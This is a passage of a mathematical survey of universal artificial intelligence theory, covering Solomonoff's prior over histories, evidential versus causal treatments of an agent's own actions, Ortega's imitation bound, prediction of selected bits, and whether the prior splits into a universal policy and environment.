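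Another proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine, and it gives less protection against dogmatic machines than one might expect. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 needs about 7 extra bits to simulate the reference machine. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the reference machine needs a constant number of bits plus the description lengths of π and ε. If π is "always play 0", both programs are short.

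A good definition might still exclude dogmatic priors, which would be useful. But it would not remove the good enough effect, because Orseau's theorem also holds for natural priors.

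## Should an agent's own actions count as evidence?

The environments in ξ assign no probabilities to actions, so an agent that plans with ξ can't learn anything from the mere fact that it chose one action over another. Hypotheses about whole histories, such as those in M, do assign probabilities to actions. To plan with them, an agent has to work out how likely each percept is under each available action, which depends on whether a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's own action.

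### One action, two predictions

Let actions and percepts be bits, and let hypotheses A and B each have prior weight 1/2. Under A, the agent plays 1 with probability 0.9 in every cycle, and the percept is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the agent plays. Under B, both probabilities are 0.1. Suppose the agent plays 1.

Ordinary conditioning treats the action as evidence, which gives the *evidential* predictions. A assigned the action nine times the probability that B did, so the weight of A rises to 0.9, and the probability of percept 1 is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent had played 0, the same calculation would have given 0.18.

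Alternatively, we can treat the action as an intervention that the agent imposes on the history. The action then carries no information about A or B, so the weights stay at 1/2 and the *interventional* prediction for percept 1 is 0.5 after either action.

If the percept is then 1, the weight of A becomes 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, under ordinary conditioning. If only the percept counts as evidence, the weight becomes 0.9.

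The gap matters for planning. If percept 1 gives a reward of 1, an agent that uses the evidential predictions would give up as much as 0.64 of reward to take action 1 instead of action 0, even though the percept doesn't depend on the action under either A or B.

The right prediction depends on where the action comes from. If a coin toss selects A or B, and the selected hypothesis then generates both the action and the percept, percept 1 follows in 82 per cent of the first cycles in which the action is 1. Suppose instead that the agent always plays 1 and B generates the percepts. After 100 cycles, about 10 percepts are 1 and 90 are 0, which favours B by a factor of 9^80. The 100 actions favour A by a factor of 9^100. Under ordinary conditioning A therefore leads by a factor of 9^20, or about 10^19, and the predicted probability of percept 1 is close to 0.9, although only about a tenth of the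 percepts are 1. The interventional prediction is close to 0.1.

M would recover from this mistake because its much larger class includes the hypothesis that the agent always plays 1 and sees 1 with probability 0.1, which fits the history better than either A or B. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees this recovery only if the policy and the environment together form a computable measure.

### Reading an environment off M

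For any semimeasure ν on histories, let env(ν) be the product of its conditional probabilities at percept positions:

env(ν)(e_1...e_t || a_1...a_t) = Π_{i≤t} ν(e_i | a_1 e_1 ... a_{i-1} e_{i-1} a_i).

Since M is positive on every string, env(M) exists. After a history h and an action a, its prediction is

M(e | ha) = Σ_ν w_ν(ha) · ν(e | ha), where w_ν(ha) = w_ν · ν(ha) / M(ha).

The action appears inside the weights. Playing a multiplies the weight of ν by ν(a | h) / M(a | h), so ν gains if it gave the action a higher probability than M did. With only A and B in the mixture, this is the calculation that gave 0.82. (Wyeth and Hutter leave the prior weight w_ν out of their printed formula, but the derivation requires it.)

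Wyeth and Hutter define *joint AIXI* as the agent that maximises expected reward under env(M). They wanted a simple model of an agent that regards its own actions as produced by the same laws as its percepts. But AIXI's actions are not samples from its beliefs. Computing them is harder than approximating any of the hypotheses, so the process that generates the history may lie outside M's class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and find that env(M) can then fail even on the copy environment.

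### Evidential and causal decision theory

The same disagreement has a long history in philosophy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, carry it over to agents that act repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state s influences both the agent's action and the percept. For a single decision, evidential decision theory predicts the percept with

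P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a),

and causal decision theory with

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The expression do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that we set the action to a and delete the factor P(a | s), which described how the hidden state s influences the action. If s is whether A or B is true, the two formulas give 0.82 and 0.5.

Newcomb's problem is the classic case for the evidential side. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent initially gives the opaque box an even chance of being full. Under the evidential formula, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking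 both. Under the causal formula, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds a thousand dollars either way. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value under the evidential formula whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions of the problem are common, because employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy and parents predict what their children intend. Someone who can read an AI system's source code may predict its behaviour far more accurately.

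The toxoplasmosis problem favours the causal side. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent is holding a kitten and would enjoy petting it, but infected people are more likely to pet kittens. An agent following evidential decision theory would not pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. But petting does not cause the infection, so the agent gives up a pleasure without becoming any healthier. Hypotheses A and B have the same structure, since the action is a sign of a good percept but does not cause it.

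### Past actions and future plans

Over several cycles, an agent also has to decide what to make of the actions it has already taken. Everitt and colleagues derive these predictions for the next percept:

evidential: Σ_s μ(s | ha) · μ(e | s, ha)

causal: Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, ha)

Here μ is the agent's model of the hidden state, its own actions and the percepts. The causal formula does not use the current action as evidence about the hidden state, but it does use all the earlier actions, which are part of the history h. An agent that has petted every kitten so far may therefore conclude that it is probably infected.

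An interventional agent goes further and never counts an action of its own as evidence. The three rules differ in the second cycle of the A and B example, if the agent plays 1, sees 1 and plays 1 again:

| Actions that count as evidence | First prediction of percept 1 | Weight of A after percept 1 | Second prediction of percept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in env(M) | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.899 |
| Past actions only | 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
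| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The causal rule of Everitt and colleagues, in the middle row, therefore does not protect against the long run of misleading actions described earlier. After 100 cycles in which the agent plays 1 while the percepts follow B, the rule assigns A the same probability as ordinary conditioning does.

An evidential agent can also treat its plans as evidence. In a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem, the agent may pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten. An agent that conditions on its whole policy takes its plan not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't have that evidence yet, so it goes to the doctor. The distinction makes no difference in causal decision theory. Everitt and colleagues prove that fixing the agent's future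 actions by intervention doesn't change the probability of the next percept.

Joint AIXI conditions on the next action but not on the actions it intends to take later, which Wyeth and Hutter call "somewhat short-sighted". They say that an alternative prior in Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) amounts to an attempt to condition on intended actions in advance. They also say that this prior is not a chronological semimeasure, but they have not published the proof.

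The A and B example shows how conditioning on future actions can break the chronological condition. Given that both actions are 1, the first percept is 1 with probability 0.890. Given that the first action is 1 and the second is 0, the actions cancel out as evidence, and the first percept is 0 with probability 0.5. After action 1, percept 1 would therefore need probability at least 0.890 and percept 0 at least 0.5. These add up to more than one, which is the same problem as with the environment whose first percept equals the second action.

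### The case for each side

Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI agent. If each copy takes the other's move as given, it does better by defecting, so the causal argument leads both to defect. But if identical programs in identical situations make the same choice, an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to cooperate too, and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. In their view, weaker links between agents' choices are widespread, because several systems may share a base model and separate agents often arrive at similar solutions to the same task. They also argue that a simplicity prior supports such links, since a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

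In these cases the action does carry information about the environment. The causal side can reply that many hypotheses link actions to percepts for no good reason, and that an agent may become more confident in them through its own behaviour. Ortega gives the example of two programs that assign the same probability to every percept after every history and action, but different probabilities to the actions. Percepts can't distinguish the two programs, but if the agent counts its actions as evidence, its beliefs still drift towards whichever program better predicts those actions. This is most harmful when the agent also uses the programs to choose its actions, as Ortega's agent does, because it then becomes more likely to repeat an early random choice.

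Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility they earn. In their examples, the causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents in the kitten example. If the agent can sign a contract, before the prediction is made, that penalises it for taking both boxes, the causal agent pays $300,000 to do so. The evidential agents don't need the contract, but they refuse to look into the opaque box even for free, because they know they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

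Causal predictions also depend on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses. We could merge A and B into one hypothesis, C, which gives every history the average of its probabilities under A and B. Ordinary conditioning still gives 0.82, because it uses only the probabilities of histories. But if C is the only hypothesis, the interventional prediction is also 0.82, because there are no weights left to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about hidden states and consider it an open question what belongs in them. A universal class doesn't settle the question, because it contains A, B and C.

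### A mixture that dominates both

Wyeth and Hutter suggest another mixture, which they consider arguably more natural than env(M). Instead of mixing the hypotheses about histories and then reading off an environment, we first turn each hypothesis into an environment and then mix:

η(h) = Σ_ν w_ν · env(ν)(h),

where ν runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures on histories. (If ν gives an action probability zero, env(ν) is undefined from there on, and we can set it to zero.) In η the hypotheses do describe actions, but those descriptions never affect the weights. With only A and B in the mixture, the prediction for percept 1 is 0.5, and the weight of A after seeing it is 0.9.

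η dominates env(M) because M is itself one of the semimeasures ν, so w_M · env(M) is a term of the sum. η also dominates ξ. If an agent in the environment ξ chooses its actions uniformly at random, the resulting distribution over histories is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears in the sum too. Its conditional probabilities at percept positions are those of ξ, and env therefore recovers ξ from it, up to the constant factor ξ(ε).

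So on any history, the logarithmic loss of η on the percepts exceeds the smaller of the losses of ξ and env(M) by at most a constant. Wyeth and Hutter find the mixture fascinating because both decision theories seem to get some weight in it while being judged by causal standards. An evidential hypothesis such as env(M) can gain weight in η only by predicting percepts well.

The drawback is that env(ν) may not be lower semicomputable, because it involves division by the probability of an action, and we have seen that division can prevent approximation from below. Wyeth and Hutter expected this to happen for some ν, but thought a clean example would be hard to find. We can construct one from the halting problem.

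List all programs, and let ν give these probabilities in cycle n:

- Action 0 is followed by percept 0 or 1, with probability 1/4 for each combination.
- Action 1 followed by percept 0 has probability 2^(-(n+2)).
- Action 1 followed by percept 1 has probability 1/2 − 2^(-(n+2)) if program n halts, and 0 otherwise.

We can approximate ν from below by running program n and raising the last probability from 0 if the program halts. Conditional on action 1, percept 1 has probability 1 − 2^(-(n+1)) if program n halts. If it never halts, percept 0 has probability one, because conditioning scales up the small probability that remains. Under env(ν), an agent that always plays 1 therefore has probability at least 1/2 of receiving the right answer about every program.

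After a run of right answers, env(ν) is at most 1/4 if the next answer is wrong and at least 1/2 if it is right. If we could approximate env(ν) from below, we could find each right answer by waiting until one of the two lower bounds passed 1/4, and so solve the halting problem one program at a time. Therefore env(ν) is not lower semicomputable.

η is not lower semicomputable either. When every action is 1, its value on the sequence of right answers never falls below w_ν/2. The values of a lower semicomputable semimeasure can stay above a positive constant only along a computable sequence, and the sequence of right answers is not computable. For the same reason, ξ does not dominate η. A program can still produce estimates that converge to η by dividing its current estimates of each ν, but the resulting estimates may go down as well as up.

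### Learning to act from examples

Ortega's narrower class avoids the division because its one-step probabilities are lower semicomputable. The mixture of the environments obtained from its members is therefore lower semicomputable too, but it is guaranteed to dominate only environments from this class.

The weights follow what Ortega calls the *intervention posterior*. After a history h = a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t, the weight of ν is proportional to

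w_ν · Π_{i≤t} ν(e_i | a_1 e_1 ... a_{i-1} e_{i-1} a_i).

This is the rule in the last row of the table, but the agent now has no reward to maximise and acts by imitation. It draws its next action from the average of the hypotheses' action probabilities, weighted by the intervention posterior. Drawing one hypothesis at random according to these weights, and then drawing the action from that hypothesis's probabilities, gives the same behaviour. In the A and B example, the agent first plays 1 with probability 0.5. If it plays 1 and sees 1, it plays 1 again with probability 0.82.

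An agent that doesn't treat its own actions as evidence can never use its history to decide between two hypotheses that predict the same percepts but recommend different actions. It needs to see someone else perform the right action, because that action is then part of a percept and counts as evidence.

Ortega therefore studies an agent and an environment that take turns writing on a shared stream of symbols. The environment might present questions with their answers. At each place where an answer belongs, a coin toss decides who writes it. If the environment writes it, the agent sees a worked example. If the agent has to write it, we compare its answer with the one the environment would have given. Let D_t be the relative entropy between the environment's distribution for the agent's t-th answer and the agent's own. Ortega proves that

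Σ_{t≥1} E[D_t] ≤ r · ln(1/w_μ),

where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and r is an upper bound on the odds that the agent has to write the answer.

If w_μ = 2^(-20) and the coin is fair, then r = 1 and the total is at most 13.9 nats. When each question has only one right answer, the expected number of wrong answers over an infinite series of questions is also at most 13.9. If the agent has to write 90 per cent of the answers, r = 9 and the bound rises to about 125.

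The first part of the proof applies the dominance argument for ξ to the symbols that the environment writes, which bounds the agent's total expected error on the answers it is shown. The second part uses the coin to relate this total to the total for answers the agent writes. The agent's prediction is fixed before each toss, so its expected error is the same whether it will see the answer or have to write it. If the coin assigns the answer to the agent with probability ρ, the toss adds ρ/(1 − ρ) times as much expected error to the total for written answers as to the total for shown answers, and r is an upper bound on this ratio.

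The result requires that the coin's bias depend only on what the agent has already seen. Given that history, the toss must also be independent of the environment's answer. Otherwise the environment could supply the easy answers and leave the hard ones to the agent. Finally, the agent must not be able to tell how the coin fell until after it answers. If it could, a hypothesis might predict the environment's answers perfectly but produce nonsense whenever the agent has to write, and the worked examples would never count against it.

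The environment μ must be a measure, so that its output never ends. The proof also assumes that μ is one of the agent's hypotheses, which for a measure means that μ is computable. The agent itself isn't computable, since Ortega assumes that it can sample from any lower semicomputable semimeasure.

Within those limits, the theorem bounds errors in the agent's *actions*, whereas the convergence theorem for ξ does not. It avoids the problem of untried actions because the environment demonstrates the right answer in the same situations where the agent may have to act. But the "right answer" is whatever the environment would have written, which may be a poor choice. Ortega says that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

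## Can a prior over whole histories learn how an environment responds?

An agent that plans with env(M) relies on M to predict percepts from actions, even when its actions are incomputable and Solomonoff's theorem may no longer apply. The simplest test is a binary sequence in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything at all:

00 11 11 00 11 00 00 11 ...

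Hutter remarked in 2009 that every child would soon predict the even bits perfectly, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's prior would. The general problem, *prediction of selected bits*, is whether M learns a computable rule that determines some bits of a sequence when no computable rule determines the rest. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) motivates the problem with classification. A program that learns to read characters receives an image, predicts the character and is then given the right answer. The answer may depend on the image in a simple way even if no computable process generates the images.

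### Where dominance falls short

On a history of the copy environment, M's total logarithmic loss is the sum of its losses on the actions and the percepts. M dominates the distribution that combines coin-toss actions with the copying rule. So if the copying rule takes 20 bits, M's total loss over t cycles is at most t + 20 bits, plus a constant.

If the agent tosses coins, almost all of this loss comes from the actions and little can come from the percepts. But if M predicts the actions better than a coin, the bound on the total allows a larger loss on the percepts. We can avoid this problem for a computable policy, because M also dominates the hypothesis that combines that policy with the copier. For an incomputable policy, M's class may not contain such a hypothesis.

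### How M fails on repeated bits

Lattimore and colleagues proved that M can fail. They constructed a sequence ω̄ in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but M infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability below some fixed number less than one.

They begin with a finite string z after which M has hardly any probability left for a next bit. To find one, choose a number n, start with the empty string, and run the program that approximates M from below. When the estimate for either M(z0) or M(z1) passes 2^(-n), extend z by the *other* bit, and repeat. Each extension abandons a branch whose probability under M is more than 2^(-n). The abandoned branches don't overlap, so their probabilities sum to at most one, and so there are fewer than 2^n extensions. After the last extension, neither M(z0) nor M(z1) ever passes 2^(-n), so their sum is at most 2^(1-n).

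M(z) itself is much larger. A program that contains n can carry out the procedure and print the bits of z as it finds them. Nothing in the procedure reveals that the last bit is the last, so the program goes on checking the estimates forever and prints nothing more. M includes this program, so M(z) ≥ c · 2^(-K(n)) for some constant c > 0. Dividing gives

M(0 | z) + M(1 | z) ≤ C · 2^(1-n+K(n)).

Since K(n) is at most about 2 log_2 n, the right side tends to zero as n grows. For n = 30, K(n) is at most about 10, and the bound is C · 2^(-19), or C divided by about half a million.

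The second step joins infinitely many such strings into one sequence ω = z^1 z^2 z^3 .... An earlier stretch x could raise M's probability for the bit after z, but only by a limited factor:

M(b | xz) ≤ C · 2^(K(x) + K(length of x)) · M(b | z).

We can always choose the next z with an n large enough to outweigh this factor. Along ω, the combined probability of the two possible next bits then gets arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

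Finally, we double every bit of ω to get ω̄. Suppose the odd-position bit ω_n has just appeared in ω̄ and its copy is next. A fixed prefix turns any program that prints ω_1...ω_n and then nothing more into one that prints ω_1 ω_1 ... ω_{n-1} ω_{n-1} ω_n and then nothing more. Another fixed prefix undoes the doubling, so M assigns the doubled string at most a constant times the probability it assigns ω_1...ω_n. The share of probability that M loses at this point of ω̄ is therefore at least some constant d > 0 times the share it loses after ω_1...ω_n. Since M loses nearly everything at infinitely many points of ω, it loses at least d/2 at infinitely many points of ω̄ where an even-position bit is next, and the correct bit there has probability at most 1 − d/2.

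The theorem concerns the M produced by feeding coin flips to a universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov allow M to be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, and they suspect that the failure then occurs for only some choices of M.

### Why env(M) does not dominate ξ

Wyeth and Hutter treat the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts, so that the rule becomes the copy environment. Under env(M), the probability of percepts that match the actions is

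env(M)(a_1...a_t || a_1...a_t) = M(a_1 | a_1) · M(a_2 | a_1 a_1 a_2) · ... · M(a_t | a_1 a_1 ... a_{t-1} a_{t-1} a_t).

When the agent plays the odd bits of ω̄, no factor exceeds 1 and infinitely many are at most 1 − d/2, so the product tends to zero. The mixture ξ assigns the same percepts a probability of at least 2^(-20), however long the history is. So no constant c > 0 satisfies env(M) ≥ c · ξ on every history, which means that env(M) does not dominate ξ.

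env(M) has infinite total logarithmic loss on a sequence of percepts for which ξ has a loss of at most 20 bits. If the bad factors were at most 0.9, 132 of them would bring env(M) below 2^(-20). These factors may be very far apart, because a single string z in the construction can be nearly 2^n bits long.

### What normalisation repairs

All of this damage comes from lost probability. Solomonoff himself preferred to rescale M so that the probabilities of the next bit sum to one:

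M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Most results about M don't depend on this *Solomonoff normalisation*, but it matters here. Lattimore and colleagues considered a program f that always halts and, given any string, either predicts the next bit or abstains. They proved that if f makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are correct, the probability M_norm assigns to the correct bit at those positions tends to one, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

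The proof uses *error strings*, which are strings whose last bit is the first to contradict f. No error string extends another, so the values of M on all error strings sum to at most one. Because f always halts, a program can recognise error strings and can therefore approximate from below the function that equals M on error strings and 0 elsewhere. Levin showed that any such function whose values sum to at most one is at most a constant C times 2^(-K(y)) at each string y. So M(y) ≤ C · 2^(-K(y)) for every error string y.

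Now let x be the actual sequence up to and including a bit that f predicts, and let y be the same string with the last bit flipped. Then y is an error string. A short program converts either string into the other, so K(x) and K(y) differ by at most a constant. M_norm's probability for the wrong bit is therefore at most

M(y) / M(x) ≤ C' · 2^(-K(x)) / M(x).

The numerator on the right is roughly the weight of programs that print x and halt, and the denominator is the weight of programs that print x and may then print more. Halting right after x requires information about its length. If x is a run of n zeros, M(x) stays above a positive constant as n grows, while 2^(-K(x)), which is about 2^(-K(n)), goes to zero.

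The last step of the proof is to show that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. For this, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had communicated privately in 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, and in 2026 they proved the theorem without it.

The theorem also shows that, on ω̄, the original M's probability for the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with its probability for the right one, so anyone who always guesses the more probable bit makes only finitely many mistakes. M fails only in that its probability for the right bit doesn't converge to one. Lattimore and colleagues add that this probability never falls below a certain positive constant.

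If f did not always halt, we might be unable to recognise the first error. Suppose f predicts 1 for every program that halts and abstains on the others by running forever. While f was still running, we could not tell whether it had abstained or was about to make a prediction. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules, but they extend it to rules that halt on every initial stretch of the actual sequence, even if they may not halt on other strings.

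The extension is useful for environments that would have stopped producing percepts if the agent had acted differently. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that in any deterministic environment in ξ's class, env(M_norm) predicts the actual percepts with probability tending to one, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as percepts keep arriving. If there are more than two actions or percepts, we can write them in binary and apply the theorem to each bit.

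### How many errors remain

Bauwens and Kuznetsov's proof also limits the size of the errors. It uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice assigns strings weights w(x) that total at most one, and she may only increase them. Her weights represent the rising estimates of M for the continuations that the rule forbids. Bob maintains a semimeasure B, which he too may only increase, and wants w(x)/B(x) to be small for most strings along any branch of the binary tree.

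For each positive integer i, Bob watches for i(i+1)2^i strings on one branch that all have w(x) > 2^(-i) · B(x). When he finds them, he raises B along that branch until at least one of them no longer qualifies. Raising B by δ reduces the excess of w(x) over 2^(-i) · B(x) by 2^(-i) · δ at each string, and so by i(i+1)δ in total. The total excess can't be more than the total weight, which is at most one. Bob's increases therefore add up to at most 1/(i(i+1)) for each i, and to at most one over all i, which is the most a semimeasure allows.

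So each branch has fewer than i(i+1)2^i strings with a ratio between 2^(-i) and 2^(1-i), and the squares of these ratios add up to at most Σ_i 4i(i+1)2^(-i) = 32. A few ratios above one need separate treatment. When Alice follows the estimates of M, Bob's semimeasure is lower semicomputable, so M dominates it, and the bound on the ratios gives a bound on M_norm's squared errors. If a k-bit program can check whether a string obeys the rule, these squared errors sum to at most a constant times k^4 · 4^k.

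That bound is much larger than the one for ξ, whose plain errors on a deterministic environment sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential growth is necessary. For classifiers, where each label depends only on the current input, they obtain a bound of order k^3 (log k)^4 if the programs have a fixed time limit. The copy environment is such a classifier, with the action as the input.

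Without the squares, no finite bound holds for every action sequence. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the unsquared errors always sum to at most a constant times K(f). Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that even with repeated bits, for infinitely many N, some sequences of N cycles bring the total to at least a constant times log N / (log log N)^2. This lower bound grows extremely slowly. Ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms, it reaches 10 at about N = 2^1024.

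Their argument builds on Andreev and Kumok (2014), whose paper *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* proves that this sum can be infinite. KM(x) is minus the base-2 logarithm of M(x), so each term is the ratio 2^(-K(x))/M(x) from the proof above. Even if the ratio tends to zero along a sequence, it may do so too slowly for the sum to be finite.

It follows that env(M_norm) does not dominate ξ either. If it did, its total logarithmic loss on the copy environment would have a single bound for all action sequences. The error in each cycle is at most that cycle's logarithmic loss in nats, so the same bound would apply to the total error, but no single bound on the total error holds for all action sequences. Normalisation makes the predictions converge in deterministic environments, but it does not make env(M) universal among environments.

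### Rules that leave something to chance

Neither proof of convergence covers an environment with random percepts. The noisy copier returns the action only three times in four, so every history is possible. There are no error strings, and no forbidden continuations on which Alice could place her weights.

One might try instead to copy the convergence proof for ξ. Let μ be the true environment, and let ρ be the hypothesis that takes its action probabilities from M and its percept probabilities from μ. The action probabilities cancel when we compare M with ρ on a history h:

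M(h) / ρ(h) = env(M)(h) / μ(h),

up to the constant factor M(ε). If M dominated ρ, env(M) would dominate μ, and the bound on its total relative entropy would follow as it did for ξ.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind to prove that a different universal predictor learns stochastic rules. That predictor's class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts, but M's class lacks some hypotheses that a program can compute from M's forecasts. M's action probabilities are quotients, so a program may be unable to approximate ρ from below. For the copy environment, ρ must lie outside M's class, because otherwise M would dominate ρ and env(M) would dominate the copier, which it does not. Normalising M does not make the comparison work, since env(M_norm) does not dominate the copier either.

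Like the proofs for deterministic rules, a proof for stochastic rules would therefore have to establish convergence without dominance. Lattimore and colleagues expected such a proof to need a new approach, and Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to the stochastic case. Kusum notes that her result does not settle the question for the ordinary prior, so it remains open.

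### Would an agent ever choose the bad actions?

The action sequences on which env(M) fails are hard to produce, either by chance or on purpose. If a computable policy acts in a computable environment that always responds, Solomonoff's theorem implies that M's predictions converge with probability one. An agent that chooses its actions by coin toss therefore has probability zero of producing a bad sequence. To construct one on purpose, we need to know when M's estimates have stopped passing a threshold, and no program can decide that in general.

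The problem could still affect joint AIXI, the agent that plans with env(M), because its actions may also be incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions without an adversary, or whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

There is some reason to expect M to predict well in the copy environment. Suppose the reward equals the percept, so that action 1 is always rewarded and action 0 never is. If the agent plays 1 in every cycle after some point, its history is a finite string followed by ones, which is computable, and M's predictions converge. For M's predictions to keep failing, the agent would have to keep returning to the unrewarded action in an incomputable pattern. It would also have to enter histories that have little chance of continuing under M, and the lost probability contributes no expected reward. This is not a proof,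 and it gives little reason to expect M to predict well in games where an opponent exploits any predictable pattern, since playing well there may require irregular actions.

None of this affects ξ, because its prediction bounds hold for every policy. Comparable results are hard to prove for joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter see as a justification for Hutter's decision to build a separate mixture over chronological semimeasures.

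## Can the prior over histories be divided into a universal policy and a universal environment?

M's conditional probabilities at percept positions make up env(M). Those at action positions make up a policy, pol(M), and for every history h the two multiply back to M:

M(h) = M(ε) · pol(M)(h) · env(M)(h).

So M always splits into a policy and an environment. It is harder to say whether these halves go beyond what we can build separately. We already have a universal environment, ξ. The same construction with actions and percepts exchanged gives a universal policy ζ, a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable policies that dominates each of them. (As with environments, ζ(h) is short for ζ(a_1...a_t || e_1...e_{t-1}).)

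One direction is easy. The product of a lower semicomputable policy and a lower semicomputable environment is a lower semicomputable semimeasure on histories, so M dominates it:

M(h) ≥ c · ζ(h) · ξ(h) for some constant c > 0.

Wyeth and Hutter obtain the product as a mixture over policy-environment pairs, weighting each pair by the policy's weight times the environment's. An action shifts weight only among the policies and a percept only among the environments, so an agent's actions never count as evidence about its environment. The environment derived from the product is ξ, up to a constant. Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, also assumes that the policy and environment are independent, so Wyeth and Hutter call it less general than joint AIXI.

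The converse would require a constant C such that M(h) ≤ C · ζ(h) · ξ(h) for every history h. If it held, a separate policy and environment would cover everything that a joint prior covers.

### Computable priors divide exactly

The converse holds for computable priors. Bauwens proves that every computable semimeasure P on histories is the product of a computable policy and a computable environment. Both factors consist of P's conditional probabilities, which a program can calculate by division. Since ζ dominates the policy and ξ dominates the environment, their product dominates P.

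The prior can be divided this way even if actions and percepts are correlated. Suppose it is the average of two hypotheses, A and B. The action and the percept are both probably 1 under A and both probably 0 under B. The policy half chooses action 1 with probability 0.5, and the environment half then produces percept 1 with probability 0.82. The probability that both are 1 is therefore 0.41, which is the average of 0.81 under A and 0.01 under B. The environment half can reproduce the correlation without a common cause because its percept can depend on the action.

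The gap between M and ζ·ξ rarely matters in practice. Suppose a computable policy acts in a computable environment that always responds, and let P be the resulting measure on histories. With probability one, M(h)/P(h) stays bounded as the history grows, and ζ(h)·ξ(h) is at least a constant times P(h). So M(h) stays within some constant factor of ζ(h)·ξ(h) along almost every such history.

M is not computable, but it is the limit of an increasing sequence of computable semimeasures, each of which factors exactly into a policy and an environment. However, these factors are quotients, which can decrease along the sequence, whereas estimates of ζ and ξ must never decrease.

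### A game about premature commitments

Bauwens turns this difficulty into a game. Alice assigns weights totalling at most 3/4 to the four possible histories of one cycle, written as action then percept: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Bob maintains a policy and an environment for the same cycle. Both players may raise their numbers at any time but never lower them. Bob wins if the product of his policy and environment exceeds Alice's weight on all four histories. Otherwise Alice wins.

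Alice first puts 1/4 on 00 and waits. Bob's product can exceed 1/4 only if at least one of its factors exceeds 1/2, and Alice's next move depends on which factor passes 1/2 first.

| Bob's reply | Alice's next move | Bob's product on that history |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor passes 1/2 | None | At most 1/4 on 00 |
| The policy gives action 0 more than 1/2 | 1/2 on 11 | Below 1/2, since action 1 has less than 1/2 left |
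| The environment gives percept 0 more than 1/2 after action 0 | 1/2 on 01 | Below 1/2, since percept 1 has less than 1/2 left |

Alice therefore always wins. Bob would win if he saw her final weights first. If she put 1/4 on 00 and 1/2 on 11, he could give actions 0 and 1 probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and make the percept after each action certain. If she put 1/4 on 00 and 1/2 on 01, he could make action 0 certain and give percepts 0 and 1 probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. But he has to respond to the first 1/4 before he knows whether she will put the remaining weight on another action or another percept.

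Alice's weights need to total only 3/4, so she can multiply them all by 4/3. Her weight on the history where she wins is then at least 4/3 times Bob's. To extend this to many cycles, she starts a new round from the history on which she is currently winning. If Bob later makes her lose on that history, she abandons the rounds she started from it and moves to the next history. Bauwens keeps a separate upper bound on each of Bob's two factors, the policy and the environment. A cycle that ends in 00 halves both bounds, one that ends in 11 halves only the policy's bound, and one that ends in 01 halves only the environment's. Alice's weight after n cycles is the product of the two bounds times (4/3)^n.

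Now let Bob's numbers be the rising estimates of ζ and ξ. Alice's strategy is computable, so her weights form a lower semicomputable semimeasure P. In the limit her winning histories join into an infinite sequence ω, and after n cycles of it

ζ(h) · ξ(h) ≤ (3/4)^n · P(h) ≤ C · (3/4)^n · M(h).

After 100 cycles, M exceeds the product by a factor of about 3 trillion, apart from the constant. This factor keeps growing, so no constant C can bound it, and the converse fails.

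### Learning only one's own lines

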